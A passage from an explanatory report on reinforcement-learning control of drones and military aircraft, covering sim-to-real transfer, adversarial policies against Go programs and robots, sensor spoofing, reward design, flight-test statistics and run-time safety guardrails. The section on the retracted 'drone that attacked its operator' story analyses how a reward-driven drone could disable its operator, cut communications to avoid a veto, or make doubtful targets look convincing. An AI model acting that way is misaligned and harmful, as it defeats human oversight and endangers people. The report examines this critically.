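This gives a loss of about 9.0 out of 100 for γ = 0.99, and about 500 out of 1,000 for γ = 0.999. Losing half the value is still a serious failure, and a realistic one. A drone would lose that much if it flew perfectly in the simulator but in reality had a 0.1% chance of crashing at each step and earned nothing after a crash. At 50 decisions a second, it would crash after 20 seconds on average.

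### Why real vehicles often do better

Total variation is a poor measure for vehicles because it ignores how far apart the outcomes are. Suppose neither the simulator nor the real drone has any randomness, and the real drone ends up a millimetre to the left of the predicted position. The two outcomes do not overlap, so *d* takes its maximum value of 1, even though a millimetre usually has almost no effect on the rest of the flight.

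What matters is how much the error in one step changes the reward the policy can expect afterwards. If that change is never more than *c*, the same derivation gives:

D ≤ γc/(1 − γ)

For example, if correcting each step's error reduces the policy's future reward by at most 0.01, the total loss is at most about 1% of the maximum, whether γ is 0.99 or 0.999. Feedback keeps *c* small because the policy observes that the vehicle is off course and steers it back. The original bound allows for every error to reduce future reward as much as a crash would.

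Errors also matter only in situations the policy visits. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version of the lemma that averages the error over the situations the policy visits in the simulator. Under this version, a poor model of spins does no harm if the policy never puts the simulated aircraft into a spin. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a related result in which models that were most accurate near high-reward situations led to better control than uniformly accurate models.

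Experiments on real quadrotors support this account of feedback. In *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy trained in simulation got a fallen drone back into the air. The team tested two low-level controllers with the policy and concluded that the more sophisticated one compensated for some of the simulator's errors. When Chen and colleagues increased their policy's rate from 50 to 100 commands a second, the average error on a fast figure-eight fell from 11.4 to 5.1 centimetres, but the change made little difference on paths with sharp corners.

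A policy can also complete its task in reality but perform worse than it did in simulation. In *ASTER* (2026), a quadrotor carrying a load on a cable took 0.98 seconds to complete one loop in simulation and 1.34 seconds in reality. Two loops took 2.87 and 3.14 seconds. The single loop therefore took 37% longer in reality, although the paper calls these differences slight.

Feedback depends on timely and accurate measurements, and it cannot undo a crash. It also cannot correct an error that requires more thrust if the drone is already at full thrust. Vehicles that operate closest to their limits therefore have the most to gain from a better simulator or a policy that tolerates more error.

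### Measuring the vehicle

The most direct remedy is to measure the vehicle's properties and use those values in the simulator. Chen and colleagues tested this on a Crazyflie, a very small quadrotor. They measured four properties, trained a policy with those values, and used it to fly the quadrotor in a figure-eight at up to 1.6 metres per second. The average horizontal error was 2.8 centimetres.

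They then changed one property at a time. In some tests they set it 30% too high to mimic a measurement error, and in others they applied domain randomization to it. The table shows the real drone's average error in centimetres.

| Property changed | 30% too high | 30% too high, randomized by 30% | Correct, randomized by 10% | Correct, randomized by 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | Failed | Failed | 4.1 | 6.6 |
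| Thrust produced by the rotors | 10.7 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| Resistance to rotation (inertia) | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 5.3 |
| Motor response time | 3.6 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 5.7 |

Accurate measurement without randomization worked better than every alternative. A wrong motor response time hardly mattered, but a wrong mass made the flight fail. Randomization made up for the wrong thrust value but not for the wrong mass, even though the true mass was within the randomized range, near its lower end.

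The smaller differences are less certain. The team trained three policies for each setting but flew only one, so a difference of a centimetre could be due to chance in training. The failures and the large error from the wrong thrust value are much stronger evidence.

The reward function can also discourage commands that work only in simulation. Chen and colleagues penalized large changes between successive commands, and the resulting policy followed the fast figure-eight with an average error of 5.1 centimetres. When they penalized the size of the commands instead, the error was 11.0 centimetres. They also tried smoothing a trained policy's commands with a filter, but this failed at every speed, perhaps because filtering adds delay.

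### Domain randomization and its cost

Ferede and colleagues found the opposite for faster drones. Their racing policies failed without randomization, even though the team had estimated each drone's properties from flight data. The table shows how many gates each policy passed in 12 seconds, with ranges covering three flights.

| Randomization | 3-inch drone, simulated | 3-inch drone, real | 5-inch drone, simulated | 5-inch drone, real |
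|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 5–7 | 59–60 | 8–13 |
| 10% | 46 | 38–39 | 58 | 46–47 |
| 20% | 43 | 35–36 | 58 | 48–49 |
| 30% | 41 | 37 | 48 | 41–42 |
| Ranges wide enough for both drones | 42 | 31 | 53 | 46 |

Randomizing by just 10% turned failure into fast flight. More randomization further narrowed the gap between simulation and reality but reduced speed. With 10%, the 5-inch drone passed 20% fewer gates in reality than in simulation. With 30%, it passed 13% fewer, but its average real speed fell from 8.7 to 7.0 metres per second.

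The simulated scores were a poor guide to which policy to fly. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend checking this with the correlation between simulated and real results, where 1 means that better scores in simulation reliably predict better scores in reality. Across the four specialized policies for each drone, the correlation between simulated and real reward is about −0.5, though four policies are too few for a precise figure. The policy with the highest simulated reward was the one that failed, so choosing by simulation alone would have picked the wrong policy for both drones.

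The two studies' results probably differ because their drones had different tasks. Chen and colleagues flew their drone slowly, and their policy commanded thrust and turn rates while a conventional controller adjusted the motors. The Delft policy commanded the motors directly at up to 13 metres per second, without those corrections and with less room for error. Randomization therefore seems most useful when a small error in the model can end the flight, or when nobody can measure an important property accurately.

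Adding more kinds of randomization does not always help either. *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* (2026) reports that randomizing the delay settings made no significant difference to the real performance of a drone that flies through narrow gaps. The drone's training already included random pushes and variations in how it responded to commands. Many projects combine several remedies, as *E2E-Fly* (2026) does with measurement, delay compensation, randomization and simulated noise. Only tests that remove one remedy at a time can show which of them matter.

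### Correcting the simulator and adapting in flight

A learned correction can capture effects that the simulator's equations leave out. Swift's designers used flight data to make such a correction before a race, but a correction made beforehand cannot cover later changes, such as a new load or a gust.

*Learning on the Fly* (Pan, Xing and colleagues, 2025) repeats the process during flight. The system records the last few seconds of a quadrotor's motion and compares the measured acceleration with a simple physics model's prediction. Small neural networks learn the difference, which the system adds to the simulator. Every five seconds, the policy trains briefly in the corrected simulator, and the updated version replaces the one flying the drone.

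The training takes about 1.5 seconds because the simulator is differentiable, so the program can directly calculate how a small change in the policy would affect the reward. PPO has to estimate this from many trials.

The team compared methods in a separate, more realistic simulator, where a constant force pushed the drone off course. One competing method, DATT, combined domain randomization with a running estimate of the disturbance. DATT and the adapting policy hovered about equally well when the force was within DATT's training range, with errors of roughly one centimetre. When the force was twice the maximum in DATT's training, DATT's error rose to 23.1 centimetres, compared with 10.5 for the adapting policy and 123 for a policy with no adaptation. DATT crashed when trying to follow a path under the stronger force, while the adapting policy completed it.

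Adaptation had a clear advantage only in conditions that randomization had not covered. With no disturbance, DATT followed a circle with an error of 5.8 centimetres, compared with 16.7 centimetres for the adapting policy.

Pan and colleagues also flew real quadrotors. They attached a stand that raised one drone's mass by 37%, pointed a fan at it, and found that the policy adapted after two or three updates. The paper plots these flights but reports no average errors and no DATT flights in the same wind. The improvements in its abstract, 55% over DATT and 81% over an adaptive predictive controller, come from the simulator.

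The flights also depended on motion capture and a powerful computer on the ground. Two or three updates take 10 to 15 seconds, and the drone has to stay in the air that long with a policy that does not yet suit the conditions. The method would help with a heavy load, but probably not with a sudden failure that causes a crash within a second.

A policy with a memory, like RAPTOR's, can respond much sooner because it needs no retraining. Ferede and colleagues similarly gave their racing policy its recent commands and motions, but saw no clear improvement in simulation, even when they gave the policy the drone's true properties. They suspect that longer training or different settings might change this, so it is still unclear how much memory helps in racing.

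### Training on real data

Real data can be used to train the policy directly as well as to correct a simulator. The best recent figures come from other kinds of robot. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment that trained a robot arm and a humanoid on a mix of real and simulated demonstrations. The average success rate on six real tasks rose from 45% to 83%.

This much improvement would be harder to get for a fast vehicle. A person can demonstrate a task to a robot arm repeatedly, and a failed attempt may only drop an object, whereas a failed flight can destroy a racing drone or an aircraft. Real flight data therefore come mostly from successful flights and include few examples of recovery. Real data did help OTTR's ground vehicles, but only up to a point.

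The amount of real data each system uses also affects how fair a comparison is. Swift used about 50 seconds of flight and OTTR used 30 minutes of driving. Pan and colleagues cite an aerodynamic model that needed 75 minutes of flight. *Physical AI* recommends that studies state how much real-world adaptation they used and test the system under changes it was not calibrated for. Otherwise, a policy tuned to one vehicle on one day may appear more robust than it is.

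### TIAMAT

Most of these remedies try to make the simulator more realistic or to cover a range of conditions around it. DARPA's TIAMAT programme (Transfer from Imprecise and Abstract Models to Autonomous Technologies) is testing a different approach. *From Abstraction to Reality* (Noorani, Serlin and colleagues, 2025) proposes training on many simple simulators, with only limited use of realistic ones. The simulators would differ in appearance and physics but share underlying concepts, such as the fact that doors of any design provide access.

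The main motive for DARPA's *Transfer from Imprecise and Abstract Models to Autonomous Technologies* is speed. It says that training in realistic simulators can take months or years, and aims to move a system to a new environment on the same day. The programme has two 18-month phases. The first transfers policies between simulators, and the second transfers them to real machines. Plans for the second phase include a competition in which a four-legged robot has to carry out tasks at an undisclosed location after eight hours of practice there. Another competition uses autonomous racing cars.

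No results from either competition appear to be public. Some TIAMAT-funded research has come out, including *PolaRiS* (2025), which uses simulation to evaluate robot policies. *PolaRiS* had several other sponsors and does not test the programme's central idea.

Some evidence suggests the idea could work for choosing a route. The Munich team's driving policy worked on real vehicles after training on simple maps, though it needed a separate controller to handle the physics. The Crazyflie tests suggest that low-level control will be harder, since a 30% error in mass made a policy fail. TIAMAT's teams would have to show that a policy can learn properties such as mass within hours on the real machine.

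## Opponents, interference and badly specified rewards

The sim-to-real failures described so far were accidental results of distribution shift, a mismatch between the situations a policy was trained on and those it is used in. Combat makes this problem worse because an enemy looks for situations in which the policy fails and tries to create them.

Suppose a policy fails in one situation out of a thousand. If situations arise by chance, it succeeds 99.9% of the time. An opponent who finds the bad situation and can bring it about at will may win almost every time. If J(π, x) is the expected reward of policy π under conditions x, the two measures are:

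average performance = mean of J(π, x) over the conditions that arise by chance

worst-case performance = lowest J(π, x) over the conditions an opponent can create

Lap times, interception rates and kilometres driven without help all measure average performance. Domain randomization also mainly improves average performance, because it draws training conditions at random.

### Opponents trained against one policy

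An adversarial policy is an opponent trained to exploit the weaknesses of one policy, the victim. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained such opponents for games between simulated robots. The victims had learned through self-play for at least 680 million steps. The researchers froze each victim and used PPO to train a new opponent against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% as long. The opponent could influence the victim only by moving its own body, which the victim observed, and could not tamper with the victim's software or sensor data.

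In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker. An adversarial blocker won 86% of the time, compared with 47% for an ordinary one. The adversarial blocker never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games, so unfamiliar behaviour alone does not explain why the runner fell against the adversarial blocker. When the team hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner beat the adversarial blocker 99% of the time, but the ordinary blocker's win rate rose from 47% to 78%. Seeing the blocker's position had helped the runner against normal opponents but had also let the adversary mislead it.

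The attack worked less well when the adversary had less freedom. In a sumo game, where falling over meant losing, the adversary did worse than ordinary opponents against two of the three humanoid victims. It did worse still with four-legged robots, which have fewer joints for the victim to observe. This is mildly encouraging for policies that receive only an opponent's position and velocity, since an aircraft can't change either freely. A policy that works from camera images has far more inputs that an opponent might influence.

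Gleave and colleagues also tried training the runner against the adversary as a defence. This cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%, but the runner lost its ability to beat the ordinary blocker. Training against both opponents reduced this loss. New adversaries trained against the retrained runners won at least as often as the old one, but they had to obstruct the runner physically, by lying where it would trip over them, instead of confusing it.

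### Superhuman Go programs

These robots were not especially good at their games, but a much stronger policy was also vulnerable. KataGo was the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go and played far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary with about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, but it lost to human amateurs.

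The adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from game records and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games.

More search helped KataGo only somewhat. The adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo used ten million search steps per move. That much search takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, while a flight controller has a few milliseconds to act.

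KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions where the trick was under way. The original adversary's win rate fell to almost zero, but after further training the adversary won 47% of games against a defended version at a superhuman setting.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence at a larger scale and also tested nine alternating rounds of attack and defence. They then trained new adversaries against the resulting Go AIs.

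| Defence | KataGo's search steps per move | New adversary's win rate | Adversary's computing, as a share of the defended program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on positions from known attacks | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% | Under 5% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |

The defences made attacks harder when KataGo searched deeply, but attacking still took much less computation than defending. Most successful attacks were variations on the ring attack, which a novice can learn to counter. A Go program with a different type of neural network had the same weakness, so the network design was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that meets only opponents that play as it does may never learn to correct a mistake they share.

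The Go attacks do not carry over directly to combat. The adversary played a huge number of games against a frozen copy of KataGo, and an enemy may have no copy of a military policy. The attack was much weaker without a copy of the target, and the same adversary won only 6.1% and 3.5% of its games against two other Go programs. But the human expert only had to understand the weakness and did not need a copy during play. Developers also normally freeze a policy once they have tested it, so an enemy can keep exploiting any weakness it finds until the next update.

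### Training against a varied population

If self-play is too narrow, training against more varied opponents should help. The survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024) describes a family of methods that keep a growing population of policies and train each new one against a mixture of the others.

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, measured the benefit of training against a population of opponents in two simple games. On average, an adversary could beat a self-play policy after less than 60% of the training that policy had received. In laser tag, training a policy against 20 to 80 opponents increased the training an adversary needed to beat it, and larger populations generally helped more. In the other game, using more than two opponents brought no significant gain.

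Training against *n* opponents takes *n* + 1 times as much computing because every opponent has to learn too, so 80 opponents require 81 times as much. That is practical for laser tag, but Lockheed Martin's AlphaDogfight team, which took up to a month to train one manoeuvring policy in its simulator, would have had to run 81 such jobs.

Even compute-intensive training may leave a policy easy to exploit. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test on fighting-game agents in which a newly trained exploiter played against each frozen agent. The exploiter won 96% of fights from one side of the screen and 91% from the other against agents trained with a common method in which both players learn at the same time. The book concludes that population methods can improve robustness, but it compares them with a policy trained without a learning opponent.

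A team at KTH in Stockholm has tried population training on real drones. In *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games*, Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained one policy to chase and another to escape, over 13 generations. One method trained each policy only against the latest opponent. Another used all earlier opponents, choosing difficult ones more often. The team scored each method by its win rate against the other methods' final policies, in whichever role it played worse. Training against the latest opponent scored 0.27, and training against the population scored 0.59.

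The policies then flew two 40-gram quadrotors with no further training. The population-trained pursuer caught its target in 27 of 31 flights, including all three against a target steered by a person. A motion capture system gave each drone the other's exact position, so the flights did not test sensing.

In simulation, the choice of opponents also unexpectedly made the pursuer worse at catching a hovering target. The training program had grouped hovering targets with ones that flew in circles and figures of eight, so success against the moving ones reduced practice against all three. Putting hovering targets in their own group fixed the problem, but an enemy might discover a gap like this before the developers do.

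Sánchez Roncero and colleagues did not run the test that KataGo failed, in which a new adversary is trained against the frozen final policy. Their results show that their policies can handle a wider range of opponents, but not how hard it would be to find an opponent that beats them.

The published air-combat results have the same limit. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Self-play and State Stacking Techniques for Noisy Air Combat* (2023), an agent trained with self-play beat one trained without it by 726 wins to 99, with 175 draws. This is good evidence that self-play helps, but the losing agent had not trained to exploit the winner. Training against a pool of opponents may also make an agent win less often against one particular member of it, as *A Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for 6-DOF UCAV Air-to-Air Combat* (2022) notes.

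### False sensor readings

An enemy can also interfere with what a policy senses. Researchers usually study this by adding a bounded error to the observation:

what the policy receives = true observation + δ, where the size of δ is at most ε

The bound ε limits the size of the interference, for example to a position error of 20 metres. Within that limit, an attacker can do more harm than random noise by choosing errors that all push the vehicle in the same direction, or by timing an error to do the most damage. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) found, in an early experiment on a policy that played the video game Pong, that deliberately chosen errors were about ten times as effective as random ones.

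Dash, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *ARMOR*, tested a simulated quadrotor with five kinds of false sensor data. The false satellite positions drifted by 1 to 20 metres for up to a minute. An ordinary RL policy flew well without interference, but crashed on every flight with false positions or false gyroscope readings.

The team compared three defences. Adversarial training alternates between improving the policy and improving an adversary that disturbs it. The adversary's reward is the negative of the policy's, so it learns to lower the policy's reward as much as it can. The hybrid defence switches between an RL policy and a conventional PID controller. ARMOR, the team's own method, first trains a network that receives the true details of the interference. A second network then learns to infer the same information from the last 200 time steps, because the true details would not be available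 in flight.

| Sensor giving false readings | Hybrid with PID | Adversarial training | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | 40% | 82% | 87% |
| Gyroscope | 32% | 78% | 83% |
| Accelerometer | 30% | 80% | 83% |
| Magnetic compass | 62% | 92% | 94% |
| Optical flow (speed from a camera) | 46% | 83% | 90% |

The figures are the share of missions that ended within five metres of the goal, a loose standard for a drone that has to fly through a gate. Still, both forms of robust training clearly helped, and no drone trained with either one crashed in these tests.

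The hybrid did poorly despite its fallback controller, crashing on 15% to 60% of flights, depending on the sensor. A PID controller is simpler and easier to analyse than a neural network, but it also relies on sensor readings to calculate the errors it corrects. If those readings are false, it will steer towards the wrong place even when it is working correctly. A fallback helps most when the policy is at fault and the sensors are sound, or when the fallback has a separate source of information.

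Adversarial training also failed against unfamiliar interference. A policy trained only on false satellite positions completed none of its missions when the gyroscope readings were wrong instead, and crashed on 60% of them. A policy trained only on gyroscope errors completed 5% of its missions when the satellite positions were false. ARMOR completed 60% and 70% of its missions in the same two tests. Errors that built up slowly reduced the success rate of adversarial training to 63% and ARMOR's to 81%.

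Even these tests may be too easy. The false readings followed preset patterns, such as a steady drift, and nobody tailored them to ARMOR's weaknesses. The Go results suggest that a defence should be tested against attacks designed later by someone who knows how it works. The tests also used one simulated vehicle, so they do not show how well the defences would work when interference is combined with the sim-to-real gap.

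*ASGARD* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026), a later study from the same laboratory, tested attacks that alter a policy's commands before they reach the motors. ARMOR offered little help because it protects the policy's inputs. With one of four commands corrupted, it completed 50% of missions, compared with 40% for an ordinary RL controller. With all four corrupted, neither completed any. A new defence that checks and corrects outgoing commands completed 95% of missions with one command corrupted and 67% with all four corrupted.

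Robust training has drawbacks even when it works. In the ARMOR experiments, adversarial training took about twice as many steps as the team's own method to reach the same reward. *Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace* (2025) trained drones to avoid collisions while an adversary controlled between 10% and 40% of each action. The final reward became less predictable as the adversary's share increased.

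### Jamming and real vehicles

Spoofing gives the policy false positions, while jamming drowns out a signal so that the policy receives nothing from it. Jamming is usually easier to notice, but the vehicle then has to manage without that information. The ARMOR tests covered only false readings.

The papers on the RL flights and drives described earlier report no tests under deliberate jamming or spoofing. Either would probably have badly affected vehicles that depended on satellite navigation, such as the Warthog and Moose. MonoRace's flights with a faulty camera cable come closest to a jamming test.

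Opponents can also target learned detectors. In the interceptor project, a bird or passing aircraft could produce a false detection even without an attack. According to DARPA's *SABER*, researchers have confirmed that physical patches can help objects evade an AI system, but usually under much more controlled conditions than a battlefield. A policy that relies on a fooled detector would fly towards the wrong object or ignore the right one, even if the policy itself worked correctly.

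### Rewards that leave something out

A policy can also fail with accurate sensors and no enemy if its reward function omits something people care about. Training maximizes the reward as written, so the policy will sacrifice any amount of what was omitted for a tiny gain in reward. More training doesn't correct this, because the policy is already doing what the function rewards.

Gorton and colleagues note that a fighter pilot may have to limit resource use, avoid being detected because of careless sensor use, and keep risk low. Suppose a policy earns 10 points for hitting a target and loses nothing for using its radar. It will leave the radar on throughout the mission if this makes a hit even slightly more likely, although a real enemy could detect the signal.

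Adding a penalty for losing the aircraft determines how much risk the policy will accept for a better chance of a hit, and that trade-off may be wrong. Suppose a hit earns 10 points and losing the aircraft subtracts 20. A manoeuvre that raises the chance of a hit by 30 percentage points then adds 3 points to the expected reward, so the policy will accept up to 15 percentage points of extra risk to the aircraft. Few commanders would state their preferences this way, but the reward function sets them numerically. Gorton and colleagues describe methods that keep a separate reward for each objective. These make the trade-offs easier to see, but someone still has to identify all the objectives and decide how much each one matters.

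Simulated dogfighters made head-on gun attacks partly because the contest did not penalise collisions. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues foresaw a similar problem and could measure it, so they were able to address it in the reward. Their pursuer received the full bonus for a capture only if it approached at no more than 1.5 metres per second, and the bonus shrank quickly above that speed. This worked in the recorded real captures, where the median closing speed was 0.73 metres per second and the highest was 1.68.

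### The drone that attacked its operator

The best-known example of a badly specified military reward is a simulation that never took place. Col. Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. According to PolitiFact, he said a simulated drone had to find and destroy missile sites, with a human making the final decision. In his account, training had taught the drone that destroying the sites was preferred, so it attacked the operator when the operator refused permission.

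The story spread widely after the society published a summary. The Air Force denied that any such simulation had taken place and said the remarks had been "taken out of context", according to Silicon UK's *US Air Force Denies Simulated AI Drone ‘Attacked’ Operator*. On 2 June, the society added a notice in which Hamilton admitted he had misspoken. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* quotes the notice, which describes the story as a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. TWZ reported that Hamilton also said the Air Force had not tested any weaponized AI in this way, "real or simulated".

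The story is therefore not evidence about any actual system, but Hamilton's claim that the outcome was plausible can be examined separately. Suppose a drone earns one point for each site it destroys, and an operator forbids three strikes out of ten. The drone earns seven points if it obeys, and ten if it can remove the veto by disabling the operator without a penalty. A penalty of more than three points would make obeying better than disabling the operator, but the drone might still avoid both the veto and the penalty by cutting off communications.

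The story also depends on assumptions about the simulator. An RL policy learns from what it tries in training, so the simulator would have to let the drone attack the operator and treat the operator's silence as permission to strike. If the drone earned points only for strikes that the operator had explicitly approved, disabling the operator would stop it from earning more. It might still gain points by making a doubtful target look convincing, so people would have to keep looking for bad incentives after changing the rule.

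### Testing military systems: SABER

Most of the evidence on deliberate attacks comes from games and simulators, and DARPA states that the operational security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". Its SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) aims to build a team that attacks military AI systems in realistic conditions to find their weaknesses. The programme focuses on autonomous ground and air systems that could enter service within one to three years.

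The programme is still developing its methods, and no findings appear to be public. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems. Lockheed Martin is also taking part.

It is also unclear how much SABER will reveal about RL. A prospective bidder asked whether the programme covered language models or only smaller models, such as those for vision and RL. DARPA replied in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that the focus was on "discriminative AI", which usually means systems that classify their inputs, such as target detectors. SABER may therefore test whether an enemy can fool a vehicle's detector but not whether an opponent can outmanoeuvre its policy.

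## Testing, safeguards and certification

SABER's testers will search for failures, whereas most flight tests only count the failures that happen to occur. If there are few flights, a policy that fails often can still complete them all without a failure.

### What a flight record can prove

Suppose a policy fails on a fraction *p* of its flights, and the flights are independent and alike. Its chance of completing *n* flights in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the failure rate at which such a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

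(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Flights, all without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 21 | 13% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The X-62A made 21 test flights for the ACE programme. The public record doesn't establish that all of them were free of failures, but even if they were, the failure rate could still be one in eight. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 flights without a failure, or more than eight years at ten flights a day. A single failure would raise the number of flights needed to about 47,000.

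The interceptor's developers counted three successes in six attempts against a real aircraft. The 95% interval for the true success rate is 19% to 81% by the Wilson method, a common approximation, and 12% to 88% by an exact calculation. The result is therefore consistent with a policy that succeeds one time in four or one that succeeds three times in four.

Real flights are rarely independent. Flights on the same day share the weather, the aircraft and its calibration, so ten of them may provide little more evidence than one. Test results also apply in service only if the conditions are similar, and an enemy will try to create different ones.

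Changing the software weakens the evidence further, and engineers changed the X-62A's software almost daily. If the 21 flights had tested seven versions, three flights each, without a failure, the 13% limit would still apply to the average failure rate over all 21 flights. But only the last version would go into service, and three flights without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 63%. To count the earlier flights as well, engineers would have to show that their changes did not affect safety, which is hard after retraining because it can alter every weight in a network.

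Simulation can supply 30,000 flights cheaply, but it measures the failure rate in the simulator. The real rate can be higher by as much as the total variation distance between simulated and real flights:

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + d

Here *d* compares whole flights, not single steps. If one real flight in 100 includes something the simulator never produces, such as a false target, *d* is at least 0.01. This method then can't show that the real failure rate is below 1%, however many simulated flights succeed.

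### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance reduces how much engineers have to prove about the policy. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe it as a supervisor for human pilots and for complex controllers whose safety is difficult to verify. A basic system works in three steps:

1. A monitor reads the vehicle's position and motion, and predicts whether a backup controller could still keep it within its limits.
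2. A switching rule leaves the policy in control while the backup would have room to spare, and overrides the policy before that room runs out.
3. The backup carries out a simple manoeuvre that engineers can analyse by conventional methods, such as levelling the wings and pulling up.

The monitor has to check whether the backup could still recover the aircraft, because a steep dive may be harmless at 5,000 metres but unrecoverable at 500. If the system waits until the aircraft reaches a limit before switching, even a perfect backup will be too late.

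A safeguard can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose the policy would break a limit on no more than one flight in 100, and the safeguard fails in no more than one in 100 of those cases. The combined system would then break the limit on at most one flight in 10,000. Supporting each one-in-100 figure takes about 300 trials without a failure, so roughly 600 trials could replace the 30,000 needed to test the combined system directly.

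That calculation is valid only if the safeguard's tests include the kinds of emergency the policy causes. For example, a faulty altimeter could make the policy dive and also lead the monitor to calculate that the aircraft has plenty of height. The conventional fallback in the ARMOR experiments often crashed because it relied on the same false readings as the policy.

### How close is too close

Control barrier functions give a precise rule for approaching a limit. Engineers choose a quantity *h* that is positive inside the limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. They then require:

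dh/dt ≥ −αh

The left side is the rate at which *h* changes, and α sets how quickly the vehicle may use up its remaining margin. For an altitude floor, *h* is the height above the floor, so the aircraft may descend no faster than α times that height.

With α = 0.2 per second, the aircraft may descend at up to 100 metres per second when 500 metres above the floor, but only at up to 10 metres per second when 50 metres above. At the floor it may not descend at all. If it always descends at the maximum allowed rate, it takes 11.5 seconds to go from 500 metres to 50, then another 11.5 to reach 5, and in theory it never crosses the floor.

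The rule assumes that the aircraft can slow its descent as quickly as required. Suppose its strongest pull-up reduces the descent rate by only five metres per second every second. Stopping a descent of 100 metres per second then takes 100² / (2 × 5) = 1,000 metres, twice the 500 metres available. To stop within that height, the aircraft must be descending at no more than about 71 metres per second, or about 66 if the pull-up starts one second late.

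A useful barrier therefore has to account for the manoeuvres the vehicle can still make. In this example, *h* could be the height left after the strongest possible pull-up. Such a formula is much harder to find for a fighter that can turn, climb and roll at once.

### Guardrails on the X-62A

Singletary and colleagues avoided that formula by simulating the backup while the aircraft flew. Their system, Guardrails, predicted what would happen if the aircraft immediately began a level 180-degree turn. It calculated how close the aircraft would come to any limit during the turn and checked whether it could finish the turn.

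At 200 metres per second and a 60-degree bank, a turn has a radius of about 2.4 kilometres, so an aircraft flying straight at a boundary has to start turning at least that far away. In practice it needs somewhat more room, because rolling into the bank takes time.

Guardrails does not switch abruptly between the pilot and the backup. It blends their commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

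λ = e^(−βm)

Here *m* is the predicted margin, or zero if the prediction is negative, and β sets how sharply the system intervenes. If β is 1, the pilot has 95% of the control at a margin of 3, about half at a margin of 0.7, and none at a margin of zero, where the backup has full control. Singletary and colleagues prove that this blend keeps the modelled aircraft in states from which the backup can save it, even though Guardrails does not enforce the inequality for dh/dt directly.

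The team tested Guardrails on the X-62A over five flights in September 2024, covering 14 test points. They call this the first use of this kind of control on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. A human pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. In one test, the pilot tried to climb through an imaginary ceiling at 22,700 feet (6,900 metres) and then descend through a floor at 18,700 feet (5,700 metres). In another, which lasted ten minutes and also included altitude and g-force limits, the pilot repeatedly tried to cross a geofence, a virtual boundary around permitted airspace.

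The altitude and geofence limits held, but the measured g-force exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. The aircraft also bounced gently when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, because control shifted back and forth between the pilot and the backup. A stronger intervention would reduce the bouncing but leave the pilot with less control.

Some tests also caused rapid losses of speed, which Guardrails was not controlling. A safeguard that enforces one limit can thus push the aircraft towards another that it isn't monitoring. The team suggests adding limits on pitch and angle of attack to prevent these losses of speed.

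Deliberately trying to break the limits is a much better test than ordinary flying, but the sample is small. Even if all 14 test points were independent and free of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 19%, or 45% if each flight counted as a single trial. The mathematical proof adds support for situations nobody flew, provided the model is accurate enough.

The flights also don't show how Guardrails would work with a learned agent. If an agent trained without the safeguard flew with it, the aircraft would stop responding normally near a limit, which is a form of distribution shift. An earlier study, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), used a related system to supervise a neural network, but only on a simulated X-62A and for the fairly simple task of holding a given altitude, heading and speed.

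Similar safeguards also work on small aircraft. Singletary and colleagues describe outdoor tests in which an earlier version stopped a quadrotor travelling at more than 100 km/h before it crossed a virtual wall. A quadrotor's backup manoeuvre is easier because it can stop and hover.

### Automatic collision avoidance

Automatic ground collision avoidance is an older form of run-time assurance that F-16s have used in regular service since 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map, and if it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. According to Singletary and colleagues, flying into the ground is the leading cause of death in F-16 accidents. Hard turns can make pilots lose consciousness or become disoriented, so a warning alone may not save them.

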